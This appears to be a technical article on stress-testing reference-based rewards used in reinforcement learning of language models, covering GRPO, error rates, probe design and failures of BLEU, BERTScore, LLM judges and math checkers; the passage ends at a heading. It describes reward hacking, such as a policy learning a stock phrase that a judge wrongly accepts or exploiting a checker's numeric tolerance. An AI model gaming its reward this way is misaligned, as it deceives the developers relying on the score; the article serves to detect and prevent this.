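# Testing reference-based rewards with wrong, copied, reworded and meaningless answers

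## How a reference-based reward works and what a stress test asks of it

A reference-based reward is a score used to train a language model. A program computes it by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer that the developers trust, which may be a short answer, a worked solution or an expert demonstration. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers have trained reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 in this way. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a test set for such rewards, expresses the reward as a function of three inputs, R(question, reference, response). Reward models trained on human preferences take only the question and the response.

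Reference-based rewards are appealing because the reference ties the score to something outside the model. But training uses only the score, which can rise without the answers improving. Researchers therefore test a reward on answers whose correct score they already know.

### One training step

Suppose the question is "If you cut an 8-metre rope into 5 equal pieces, how long is each piece?" The reference answer is 8/5. The language model in training, called the policy, writes four separate answers, or rollouts, that end in 1.6, 0.625, 8/5 and 3. A checking program that treats 1.6 and 8/5 as equal gives the rollouts rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0.

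A widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the rollouts with each other. For each one it computes an advantage, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation. With rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The update changes the model's parameters to make the two +1 rollouts more probable and the other two less probable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as also clipping large changes and penalising drift from a fixed copy of the model. The process then repeats with new questions and rollouts.

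Only reward differences within the group affect the update, so the model learns nothing from four rollouts with the same reward. A mistake in scoring one rollout also changes the advantages of the others. Suppose the program compares strings and misses that 1.6 equals 8/5. The rewards become 0, 0, 1, 0, and the advantages about −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 and −0.58. The update now penalizes one correct answer as much as the two wrong ones. The other correct answer gets a larger advantage than before, a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that this division produces larger advantages for questions whose rollouts vary little in correctness.

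The reward need not be 0 or 1. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) argues that GRPO can also learn from graded scores, which suit tasks where quality is a matter of degree. But GRPO can turn small differences in score into large advantages. Scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.60 give advantages of about +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, so a difference of 0.02 moves the policy at least as strongly as the difference between right and wrong did in the rope example. If that 0.02 comes from word choice, the policy learns to favor the higher-scoring wording.

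### Five kinds of reward

The rope question suits an answer checker, a program that extracts the final answer, tidies its format and uses rules to test whether it equals the reference. Such rules work best when the answer is short and has one correct value. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, notes that this kind of training on science questions has been limited to multiple choice and short answers. Yan and colleagues ran a popular checker, math-verify, on 2,000 responses, half of them correct, so guessing would score 50%. It classified 85.6% of the numerical answers correctly but only 51.6% of the free-text ones.

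Many questions about medicine or law need free-text answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, list healthcare, law, chemistry, engineering and economics among the fields to which rule checking does not naturally extend. Two doctors can give the same sound advice in almost entirely different words, and *Compute as Teacher* (2025) gives this as the reason rules are impractical there. Essays and open research questions are harder still. According to Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, this is partly because the criteria for a good answer are hard to write down, and partly because acceptable answers vary so widely. Developers who want a reference-based reward in these fields have four main substitutes for the answer checker.

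The cheapest is a **similarity metric**, a formula for how alike two texts are. The best-known, BLEU, comes from machine translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, the weights $w_n$ are usually 1/4 each, and BP penalizes answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE measures how many of the reference's word sequences the answer recovers, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in context. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the BLEU score itself as the GRPO reward. It worked better than one would expect from such formulas, which developers had long considered too easy to game for use in training.

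An **LLM judge** is a language model that receives the question, the reference and the response, and returns a verdict. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses one to give free-form answers in many subjects a graded score instead of a yes or no. The argument for showing the judge a reference is that comparing two answers is usually easier than checking one alone, which can be as hard as finding the first mistake in it. In Yan and colleagues' test, several judges were right more than 90% of the time on the free-text responses where math-verify's accuracy was close to chance.

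Zhou and colleagues use a **reference-likelihood reward**, which needs no judge. The policy writes its reasoning, the reference answer then replaces the policy's own answer, and the reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference after that reasoning. The justification is that, if exactly one string counts as correct, this probability equals the policy's chance of getting a 1 from an exact-match checker after the same reasoning. Computing this chance directly, instead of estimating it from sampled answers, makes the training signal less noisy.

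The condition that only one string is correct matters because the reward can otherwise understate the policy's accuracy. Suppose the reference is 8/5 and, after some reasoning, the policy would write 8/5 with probability 0.3 and 1.6 with probability 0.6. It would be right nine times in ten, but the reward would be 0.3. Zhou and colleagues found that a single reference still gave a useful signal in their experiments where several answers were valid. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) argues that the approach still assumes a unique right answer and so does not suit creative writing or subjective questions.

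The last substitute is a **scorer learned from demonstrations**. Cai and colleagues train a critic, a language model that is given an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question and must pick the expert's or declare a tie. The policy gets a full reward when the critic picks wrongly and a partial reward for a tie. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain expert behaviour. The critic keeps learning throughout the run, so the standard changes as the policy improves. It learns to detect whatever distinguishes the expert's answers from the policy's, which may be correctness but may also be length or tone.

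### Two error rates and the quantity J

A reward that accepts or rejects answers has two error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers it rejects. Both depend on what the designer means by "correct". In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the designer wanted sound reasoning.

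Now assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on anything else about it. A correct answer then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong answer earns FPR. The gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$$

With an error-free reward the gap would be 1, so the errors multiply it by J. Statisticians call J Youden's index. The experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) use a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2. Correct answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so J is 0.7. Anyone who knows both rates can restore the averages to 1 and 0 by subtracting 0.1 from each reward and dividing the result by 0.7, but individual rewards stay as unreliable as before.

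Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, carry the calculation through GRPO. Subtracting the group mean leaves the gap alone, and dividing by the standard deviation σ makes the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers J/σ. If half the rollouts are correct, the error rates above reduce that difference from 2 to about 1.4. In their model the sign of J settles the direction of training:

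- above zero, the policy shifts towards correct answers, more slowly as J shrinks;
- at zero, the reward gives no direction;
- below zero, wrong answers take over.

When Gupta and Joshi trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and injected errors at random, its accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. A coin flip has a J of zero, yet random rewards have raised some models' benchmark scores, which Gupta and Joshi still consider unexplained.

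The assumption behind J matters because a judge's error rates can change during training even if the judge does not. Suppose a judge is perfect except that it accepts any answer opening with a stock phrase, and 1% of the policy's wrong answers open that way. J is 0.99, which looks excellent. If training teaches the policy to open every answer with the phrase, the false positive rate rises to 1 and J falls to zero. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which a policy cannot learn to trigger, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response that the policy may learn to produce. An average error rate does not show which errors are systematic, so it helps to know what triggers them.

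### What a probe should and should not change

A probe is an answer or reference that a researcher builds so that the correct score is known in advance. The researcher usually starts from a case that the reward handles well and changes one thing. Some changes should not affect the reward, such as rewording a correct answer, because the answer is still correct. Reversing a claim in the answer or replacing the reference, however, should change the reward.

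Take the question "Why does ice float on water?" with the reference answer "Ice is less dense than liquid water, so it floats."

| Probe | Answer to score | Reference supplied | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Ice is less dense than liquid water, so it floats. | Original | Accept | A fault in extraction or formatting |
| Paraphrase | Frozen water has a lower density than the liquid, which is why it stays on top. | Original | Accept | The reward depends on wording |
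| Near-copy with one reversed fact | Ice is more dense than liquid water, so it floats. | Original | Reject | Shared words outweigh meaning |
| Fluent wrong answer | Ice floats because the surface tension of the water holds it up. | Original | Reject | Plausible style is enough |
| Meaningless text | So the of water it it than. | Original | Reject | Acceptance does not require an answer |
| Right answer, swapped reference | Ice is less dense than liquid water, so it floats. | Surface tension holds the ice up. | Reject | The verdict does not follow the reference |

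BLEU shows why a stress test should include both the paraphrase and the near-copy. Ignoring punctuation, the near-copy scores about 0.71, because nine of its ten words and most of its longer word sequences match the reference. The paraphrase scores zero in the plain version of the formula because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. A researcher who tested only exact copies and gibberish would have missed this problem.

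The swapped reference needs some defence, since the reward is then expected to reject a true statement. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) use this probe on LLM judges in *Judging Against the Reference*. They start from the rule that a reference-based judge should grade by agreement with the reference it receives. They write one answer to match the original reference and another to match the swapped one, then test each answer with each reference. Only the matching pairs should pass. In the ice example, the surface-tension answer should therefore pass when it is paired with the surface-tension reference.

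Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should follow the reference even when it seems false. Facts change over time and differ between regions, and some datasets contain counterfactual answers on purpose, so the reference may be right where the judge's memory is wrong. Following the reference also matters for training. On ordinary test questions, a judge that ignores the reference and grades from memory looks the same as one that reads it, as long as its memory is good. The two differ on questions the judge cannot answer itself, which is where the policy has the most to learn from a trusted answer.

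The table needs adjusting for some rewards. A graded score doesn't accept or reject an answer, so the researcher either picks a cut-off, as Yan and colleagues do, or requires the paraphrase to score above all the wrong answers. A reference-likelihood reward never scores the policy's final answer, so its probes have to vary the reasoning or the reference. A critic that compares two answers should declare a tie between the expert's answer and an exact copy of it.

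### Fixed probes and a policy that searches

Scoring a fixed set of answers takes little effort and is easy to repeat, and when the answers differ in only one respect, the cause of a failure is fairly clear. The result still depends on which answers the testers choose. Yan and colleagues collected responses from 22 models, had at least two people label each question's responses, and found that the judge gpt-oss-120b was right on 95.9% of the final set. They then built a harder set from responses on which five other models disagreed, and the same judge was right on 87.9%. Both sets leave out proofs and open-ended questions, so neither figure covers the essays and research questions for which developers have no other checker.

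During training, the policy samples answers, the reward scores them, and answers that score well become more common in the next round. This is in effect a search for high scores, and it can find weaknesses that no researcher thought to test for. Gupta and Joshi observe that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. They suspect that such tests understate how often a policy will find false positives it can exploit, but say that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

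A judge can also fail a probe without causing problems in training. In Rad and colleagues' model, training only re-weights answers that the policy already produces, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A judge might accept some odd string of symbols every time and do no harm, because the policy never writes that string. A failed probe therefore shows that a weakness exists, but it takes a training run to find out whether a given policy reaches it.

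To detect reward hacking, where the policy finds a way to score without being right, researchers track a held-out evaluator alongside the reward. This is a more trusted measure of correctness, such as human grading or a stricter checker, that they never use to update the policy. If the reward climbs while the held-out evaluator's score stalls or drops, the policy is reward hacking.

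## Scoring near-copies and paraphrases with text-similarity metrics

In the ice example, which used one invented sentence, BLEU gave a wrong near-copy 0.71 and a correct paraphrase zero. Researchers have found the same problem in statutes, medical reports and logical formulas, using ROUGE and BERTScore as well as BLEU. BERTScore usually penalizes rewording less than BLEU does, but it is no better at penalizing wrong near-copies and is often worse.

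### What each metric counts

The terms $p_n$ and $BP$ in the BLEU formula have exact definitions. With A for the answer, R for the reference and |A| and |R| for their lengths in words,

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min(\text{count}_A(g),\, \text{count}_R(g))}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_A(g)}, \qquad BP = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-|R|/|A|}\right)$$

where g runs over the n-word sequences, or n-grams, in the answer. The minimum caps the credit for repetition: an answer that repeats "the" twenty times earns credit for only as many as the reference contains. Because BLEU multiplies the shares for one to four words, a long answer needs long verbatim stretches to score well. *WILSON* (2026), a study of computer-written pathology reports, notes that the score approaches zero on long texts unless the wording closely mirrors the reference.

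ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by |A| gives a precision and dividing it by |R| gives a recall. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \cdot LCS(A,R)}{|A|+|R|}$$

Word-overlap F1 has the same form but counts shared words in any order. ROUGE-1 is this F1, usually computed on word stems. Word-overlap F1 is still used as a reward. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare a user's instruction with one that a model guessed from the response.

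BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns every word, or piece of a word, into a vector that depends on the surrounding text. Each reference vector $r_i$ is then paired with the most similar answer vector $a_j$, and vice versa:

$$\text{Rec} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(r_i,a_j), \qquad \text{Prec} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(r_i,a_j)$$

BERTScore is the harmonic mean of the two. "Lowers" and "reduces" now earn credit for each other, which they never do in BLEU.

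### One sentence, four edits

Take the reference "the drug lowers blood pressure and should not be given with nitrates", which has 12 words.

| Answer | Correct? | Word F1 and ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference without "not" | No | 0.957 | 0.74 |
| Reference without "the" | Yes | 0.957 | 0.91 |
| Reference with "must" for "should" | Yes | 0.917 | 0.73 |
| "it reduces hypertension patients taking nitrates must avoid it" | Yes | 0.095 | 0 |

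Deleting "not" from the 12-word reference leaves 11 shared words, so F1 is 2 × 11/(11 + 12) = 22/23. The paraphrase shares only "nitrates" with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 1/(9 + 12) = 2/21. The dangerous instruction therefore scores about ten times as high as the safe paraphrase. It also scores higher than the version with "must", which differs from the reference by one harmless word.

BLEU scores the first two rows differently only because the deleted words were in different positions. Removing the first word of a sentence leaves every remaining sequence intact, but removing a word from the middle creates six sequences that are not in the reference. The harmless "must" is also in the middle, and it lowers the score slightly more than the missing "not" does.

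BERTScore should help with the last row, since it can match "reduces" to "lowers". It helps much less with the first, where the answer omits "not". All 11 words of that answer still have a near-identical match in the reference, so precision barely changes. Recall averages over the reference's 12 words, and it falls only slightly because "not" is the only one without a close match and still gets some credit for its next-best match.

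Paraphrases of real answers also lose many points when scored by word matching. *HIVMedQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about HIV care, scored rewordings of its own gold-standard answers and found an average F1 of 0.53, even with listed synonyms counted as matches. Model answers will tend to score lower, because the benchmark's rewordings were deliberately written to keep the overlap high.

### Reversed laws

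In *LEXFLIP*, Baral (2026) ran the near-copy test on two French-language Quebec statutes about car insurance and road safety. One rule replaced *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), which turns a duty into a permission and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Other rules dropped the negation *ne … pas*, multiplied an amount by ten, swapped the insurer and the insured, changed "all" to "some", or exchanged "before" and "after". A grammar check removed edits that produced faulty French, because the errors themselves might affect a metric's score. The original and edited versions in the remaining 373 pairs share on average 93% of their combined vocabulary.

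Developers already had two checks for metrics of this kind. A sentence paired with itself should get the highest score, and a sentence paired with an unrelated one should get the lowest. Baral objects that wording and meaning change together between these two cases, so a simple count of shared words passes both checks. The reversed sentences change the meaning but hardly change the wording. Chen and Eger (2023) had used similar edits on general text, and Baral applies them to legal force.

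The two old checks still serve as a scale. A raw BERTScore of 0.98 is hard to interpret, because the metric seldom gives low values even to texts with nothing in common. Baral therefore scores each sentence s against itself, against its reversed version s′ and against an unrelated sentence u from the same statutes, and reports

$$\text{margin} = \frac{m(s,s)-m(s,s')}{m(s,s)-m(s,u)}$$

where m is the metric. A margin of 1 means that the reversed sentence scores as low as an unrelated one, and a margin of 0 means that it scores as high as an exact copy.

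| Scorer | Identical | Reversed | Unrelated | Margin | Identical ranked above reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 | 93.3% |
| LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 | 86.3% |
| Share of words in common | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 99.2% |
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 | 100% |

Reversing the law lowers BERTScore by about 2% of its range, a smaller drop than in a plain count of shared words. The other BERTScore and embedding variants did little better, with margins of at most 0.039. As the last column shows, BERTScore ranked the identical sentence first every time, but the gap was much smaller than the changes in score that ordinary differences in wording would cause, so a ranking test alone would mislead.

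The entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, did best. A faithful rewording should both imply the original and follow from it, so Baral ran the model in both directions and kept the lower value. It still failed to rank the exact copy above the reversed sentence in about 7% of pairs. Nearly every scorer failed on certain edits. Averaged over 13 scorers, the margin was 0.333 for dropping the negation, 0.069 for exchanging "and" with "or", and 0.035 for swapping insurer and insured.

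The entailment model would also have failed the older check on identical text. Its score for a sentence paired with itself averaged only 0.78 and reached the customary 99% threshold on 1.3% of items. Every BERTScore and embedding variant met that threshold on every item. A developer who discards metrics that don't give identical text a top score would therefore remove the one most sensitive to reversed meaning and keep the ones insensitive to it. Baral advises reporting the identical-pair score but not filtering on it. This makes sense for a training reward too, because a policy rarely reproduces a long reference word for word.

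A low score for identical text could still be a bad sign if correct paraphrases score just as low, and LEXFLIP can't rule this out because it contains no harmless rewordings. Baral acknowledges this gap and adds that entailment models are trained on many examples that contrast negation and quantity, so the 0.670 may partly reflect familiarity with this type of edit. No lawyer rated the edits, although it is hard to argue that "must" and "may" mean the same in a statute.

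High agreement with human ratings did not rule out the weakness. Baral also used 297 simplified insurance clauses that five law students had rated for preserved meaning. On the test portion, the difference in length between the original and simplified clauses correlated with the ratings at 0.641, while the best BERTScore, embedding or entailment metric reached 0.482. Raters deducted points for omissions, which shorten a text. Yet on the reversed laws, the length difference had a margin of 0.011, the lowest of all the metrics. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, similarly conclude from peer reviews, summaries and question answering that a metric can correlate well with human ratings and still be easy to manipulate.

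### Wrong conclusions and altered formulas

In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) collected wrong answers that are closer to what a policy might write than a reference with one word deleted. They gave seven models the abstracts behind 81 medical meta-analyses, each of which pools the results of many studies, and asked for the overall conclusion. They then repeated the task after negating the factual claims in every abstract. The models followed the false evidence and wrote fluent, wrong conclusions.

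BERTScore compared each conclusion with the published one. The seven models' average scores ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 with true evidence and from 0.840 to 0.845 with negated evidence. Five of the seven scored slightly higher with negated evidence. A panel of three LLM judges clearly separated the two conditions. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the same models between 2.55 and 3.16 with true evidence and between 0.98 and 1.19 with negated evidence. Unlike LEXFLIP, this test did not control the wording, since each model wrote two separate texts. But it shows that BERTScore's failures are not limited to artificial one-word edits.

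Formal logic offers a cleaner check, because a program can change one operator at a time. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics*, edited formulas from two datasets, FOLIO and MALLS, and compared general text metrics with specialised ones. The specialised metrics were logical equivalence, which compares truth values, and Smatch++, which compares graphs of meaning. Scores on FOLIO, where lower means a stronger reaction, included these:

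| Edit | BLEU | BERTScore | Logical equivalence | Smatch++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations added or removed | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| "And" exchanged with "or" | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| All logical operators removed | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Descriptive names replaced by letters | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

BLEU fell further than logical equivalence in three of the four rows, and further than both specialised metrics in the last two. These drops are weaker evidence that BLEU detects errors than they appear, because its score depends on how much text changes. Replacing a name such as "AwareThatDrug" with "B" changes most of the text but preserves the logical structure, so logical equivalence can reasonably stay near 1. Removing every operator also changes a lot of text, but it destroys the meaning, so a low BLEU score is appropriate. Swapping "for all" with "there exists"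 changes one symbol, and on MALLS, where nearly every formula contains such a symbol, no metric fell below 0.94.

BERTScore changed least under almost every edit, but when Thatikonda and colleagues used the metrics to rank formulas written by GPT-4o, its rankings agreed best with an LLM judge's. Because BERTScore gives 0.96 to a formula with its negations flipped, their proposal to use combinations of metrics as rewards is more promising than using BERTScore alone.

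### Why long answers are worse

Deleting one word from a copy of an N-word reference lowers word F1 and ROUGE-L by 1/(2N − 1). This is 0.043 for the 12-word drug sentence but only 0.0017 for a 300-word answer, which would still score 0.998. BLEU fell more than these metrics when "not" was deleted, but it would also be about 0.99 for the 300-word answer. Replacing ten of the 300 words with synonyms would lower F1 by 0.033, twenty times as much as deleting a "not" that reverses the key instruction. BERTScore has the same weakness because it also averages over words.

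GRPO magnifies a gap this small only when the rollouts otherwise get similar rewards, which long answers rarely do. If differences in wording alone give the group's rewards a standard deviation of 0.05, reversing the fact changes the advantage by about 0.03.

Medical reports are the best-studied long answers with references. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert one, two or many errors into reference reports on chest CT scans. Even with many errors, BERTScore fell by only about 0.02. GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to count clinical mistakes, fell by 0.08 with one error, 0.13 with two and 0.61 with many. When the researchers reworded computer-written reports and tried to keep the findings, the general text metrics fell by between 1% and 49%. Nobody independently checked that the language model had made the edits as instructed, so the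 exact figures deserve some caution.

*Beyond Fluency* (2026) found a similar pattern in reports on spine MRI scans. Superficial structural changes lowered BERTScore by 11.5% and BLEU by 12.6%, while reversed negations lowered the metrics by 6.6% and swapped anatomical locations by 5.3%. *ReEvalMed* (2025) tested metrics on chest X-ray reports with either clinically significant errors or harmless variations. According to *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), the test has 200 pairs of each kind and uses criteria that clinicians helped to write. BERTScore stayed high for the harmless variations but also for the errors. BLEU was somewhat better at penalizing errors, especially omissions, but it also penalized harmless changes.

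One remedy is to count facts instead of words. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split both reports into single findings and pair those that agree. It does not pair findings that contradict each other, however similar their wording. Leaving aside the extra weight RadSEM gives to abnormal findings, reversing one finding in ten leaves nine pairs and two unmatched findings, for a score of 2 × 9/(2 × 9 + 2) = 0.9. The length of the report no longer affects the score. In 597 of 599 sets with one synonymous and one contradictory rewrite, RadSEM scored the synonymous one higher. Its developers ran these tests themselves, and the language model can make mistakes when splitting and pairing findings.

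### Building a near-copy test for long answers

A developer can test a similarity metric this way before using it as a reward, without any training. The test needs a set of long correct answers, ideally including both references and answers in the policy's wording. The developer makes two versions of each answer, one with an edit that makes it wrong and one with a harmless edit of the same size.

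| Fact to edit | Original | Wrong version | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | It is definitely not safe with nitrates. | Delete "not" | Delete "definitely" |
| Number | Take 5 mg daily. | "50" for "5" | "Use" for "Take" |
| Entity | Stop warfarin before surgery. | "insulin" for "warfarin" | "Discontinue" for "Stop" |
| Direction of cause | Dehydration caused confusion, with fever and cough. | Swap "dehydration" and "confusion" | Swap "fever" and "cough" |

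Results should be reported separately for each kind of fact, because metrics fail on them to different degrees. BERTScore is known to handle numbers poorly. *FinNuE* (2025) varies the figures in financial sentences. In its easiest test, BERTScore failed to rank the closest figure above the most distant one in almost 8% of cases, and a model trained on financial text did no better. Word F1 gives a full score to any reordering, so it misses every reversal of cause and effect that keeps the same words. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) tested this by shuffling the words in summaries, and ROUGE-1 gave the shuffled and original versions identical scores throughout.

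Both edits need checking by someone who knows the subject. In *RadMatch* (2026), a language model inserted errors meant to be clinically significant into radiology reports, but radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. A metric is not at fault if its score barely changes after a trivial error. Automatic editing can also miss passages or insert the wrong kind of word. *REBEAL* (2026), which corrupts reference translations, could swap names in only 425 of its 705 German passages because its software found no named entity in the others. One of its printed examples begins "Weber aufgeladen" ("Weber charged"), apparently with a surname in place of a word like "fully".

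*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) used an entailment model as a rough check for accidental contradictions in its harmless edits. If the metric being tested is also an entailment model, people should check the edits instead. Otherwise, the metric will be tested only on edits that passed a similar model's check.

The edits must match in size because any change to a text may change the score. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing a patient's gender in medical questions altered a model's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing a sentence altered it 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of bias. Their procedure can also be applied to metrics. They measure the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the targeted edit changes, then ask a language model for a paraphrase that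 changes the same share to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, they use the closest attempt that changes a smaller share.

The answers being compared should also match in length and in the position of their edits. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) had a model expand and condense summaries without changing their content. BERTScore and all the overlap metrics shifted steadily with length. As the drug sentence showed, BLEU also depends on whether an edit falls at the edge of a text or in the middle.

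The metric then scores five versions of each answer against the reference: an exact copy of the reference, the harmless edit, the wrong edit, a full paraphrase and an unrelated answer. Baral's margin needs one change to make use of the harmless edit, which takes the place of the exact copy in the numerator:

$$\text{matched margin} = \frac{m(\text{harmless})-m(\text{wrong})}{m(\text{identical})-m(\text{unrelated})}$$

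For the drug sentence, deleting either "the" or "not" gives a word F1 of 0.957, so the matched margin is zero, while Baral's version would still be slightly positive. The margin should come with a confidence interval and the share of items on which the harmless edit beats the wrong one, counting ties as failures. A stricter measure is how often the full paraphrase beats the wrong near-copy. For the drug sentence, it does not do so on word F1, ROUGE-L or BLEU.

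For a training reward, the gap must also be large relative to the ordinary variation between answers. Xu and colleagues divide the average change in score by the standard deviation of the scores, which makes metrics with different scales comparable. This works for model-written answers, but exact copies of references all score about the same, so dividing by their near-zero standard deviation makes even a trivial drop look very large. The standard deviation among several rollouts to the same question is a better divisor, since GRPO divides by the same quantity. A developer can sample those rollouts from the untrained policy and score them before the first update.

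## Reworded correct answers and swapped references

Unlike text-similarity metrics, which compare wording, answer checkers and LLM judges should compare meaning. They should still accept a correct answer after it is reworded, but reject it when the reference is swapped for a different answer. Both tests are needed because a judge that accepts everything passes the rewording test, and a program that only searches the answer for the reference's exact words passes the swap test.

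### Rewriting the reference

In the simplest form of the rewording test, the researcher submits the reference itself as the answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) cites Hugging Face's evaluation guidebook, which reports that one harness, a program that runs a benchmark and marks the answers, accepts only about 94% of its own reference answers. The guidebook attributes the rejections to problems with LaTeX, the markup in which models usually write mathematics. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, ran the same check on LLM judges by having them grade the experts' reference answers.

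Errors in marking can also distort public rankings. Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 models submitted to its leaderboard because the mathematics checking was broken (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). It switched to math-verify, one of the checkers that Xin tested.

Xin tested four checkers to find out which kinds of answers they misjudge. She took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them by rule. Some rules cannot change an answer's value, such as adding a full stop or a line break, switching between equivalent LaTeX commands, or writing 1/3 as 12/36. Any rejection of these rewrites is therefore a false negative, and nobody has to judge the case. Other rules deliberately change the value, so any acceptance is a false positive. In all, 43 rules in 14 categories produced 307,420 verdicts.

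| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest category of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic tests | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| math-verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

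Both math-verify settings accept one half written in LaTeX and reject the same expression with a full stop after it. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so naming math-verify without its settings does not specify the reward. The cascade never rejected a rewrite it processed, but it crashed or otherwise returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites.

The 93.0% partly reflects the mix of tests. Whitespace and punctuation edits made up half of the tests for the default setting, which rejected 37.2% of them. It rejected almost the same share of rewritten sets, 37.5%, but only 634 tests were of that kind. A policy that often answers with sets would therefore have a problem that hardly shows in the total. The 53.8% to 95.2% range also depends on the tests, which differed somewhat between the four checkers because Xin scored each one only on the categories it is claimed to handle.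 Without the synthetic references, the range narrows to 57.5%–88.3% and the cascade moves into first place.

Studies of real model outputs also find that rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In the work that Gupta and Joshi survey, such checkers accepted on average 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. At least 99% of the mathematical answers they accepted were correct. Another audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

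The effect of a false negative on training depends on how the rollouts for one question vary. If the checker rejects correct answers that end with a full stop, and only some of the correct rollouts end with one, GRPO makes the full stop less common and the checker's mistakes become rarer without much harm. If all the correct rollouts end with one, every rollout gets zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that checker failures cluster within groups of rollouts, with a correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts, although some of that correlation may come from the question's difficulty.

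Rules can only confirm that a reworded answer is correct if it is equivalent to the reference for every question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) points out that 1 + 3.14 is wrong when a problem requires an exact answer and the reference is 1 + π, but can be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. A checker that compares the two expressions without seeing the question can't get both cases right.

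### An error that begins at 10,000

Xin's value-changing edits included answers that were off by one. Three checkers rejected all of them. The cascade accepted some because its numeric test uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which means that it accepts an answer a for a reference r when

$$\frac{|a-r|}{|r|} \le 10^{-4}$$

If the reference is 9,999 and the answer is 10,000, the relative error is 1/9,999, or about 0.00010001, so the answer narrowly fails. If the reference is 10,000 and the answer is 10,001, the relative error is exactly 0.0001, and the wrong answer passes. The allowance grows with the reference. For a reference of 250,000 it is 25, so the test accepts all 51 whole numbers from 249,975 to 250,025.

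The results followed this arithmetic exactly. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers with references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with references at or above it. The overall false positive rate of 16.0% on these edits doesn't show this split. On problems with large answers, a policy that miscounts by one would receive the full reward every time. A tolerance makes sense for rounded decimals, but comparing whole numbers exactly would remove the error.

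### Human-labelled answers in VerifyBench

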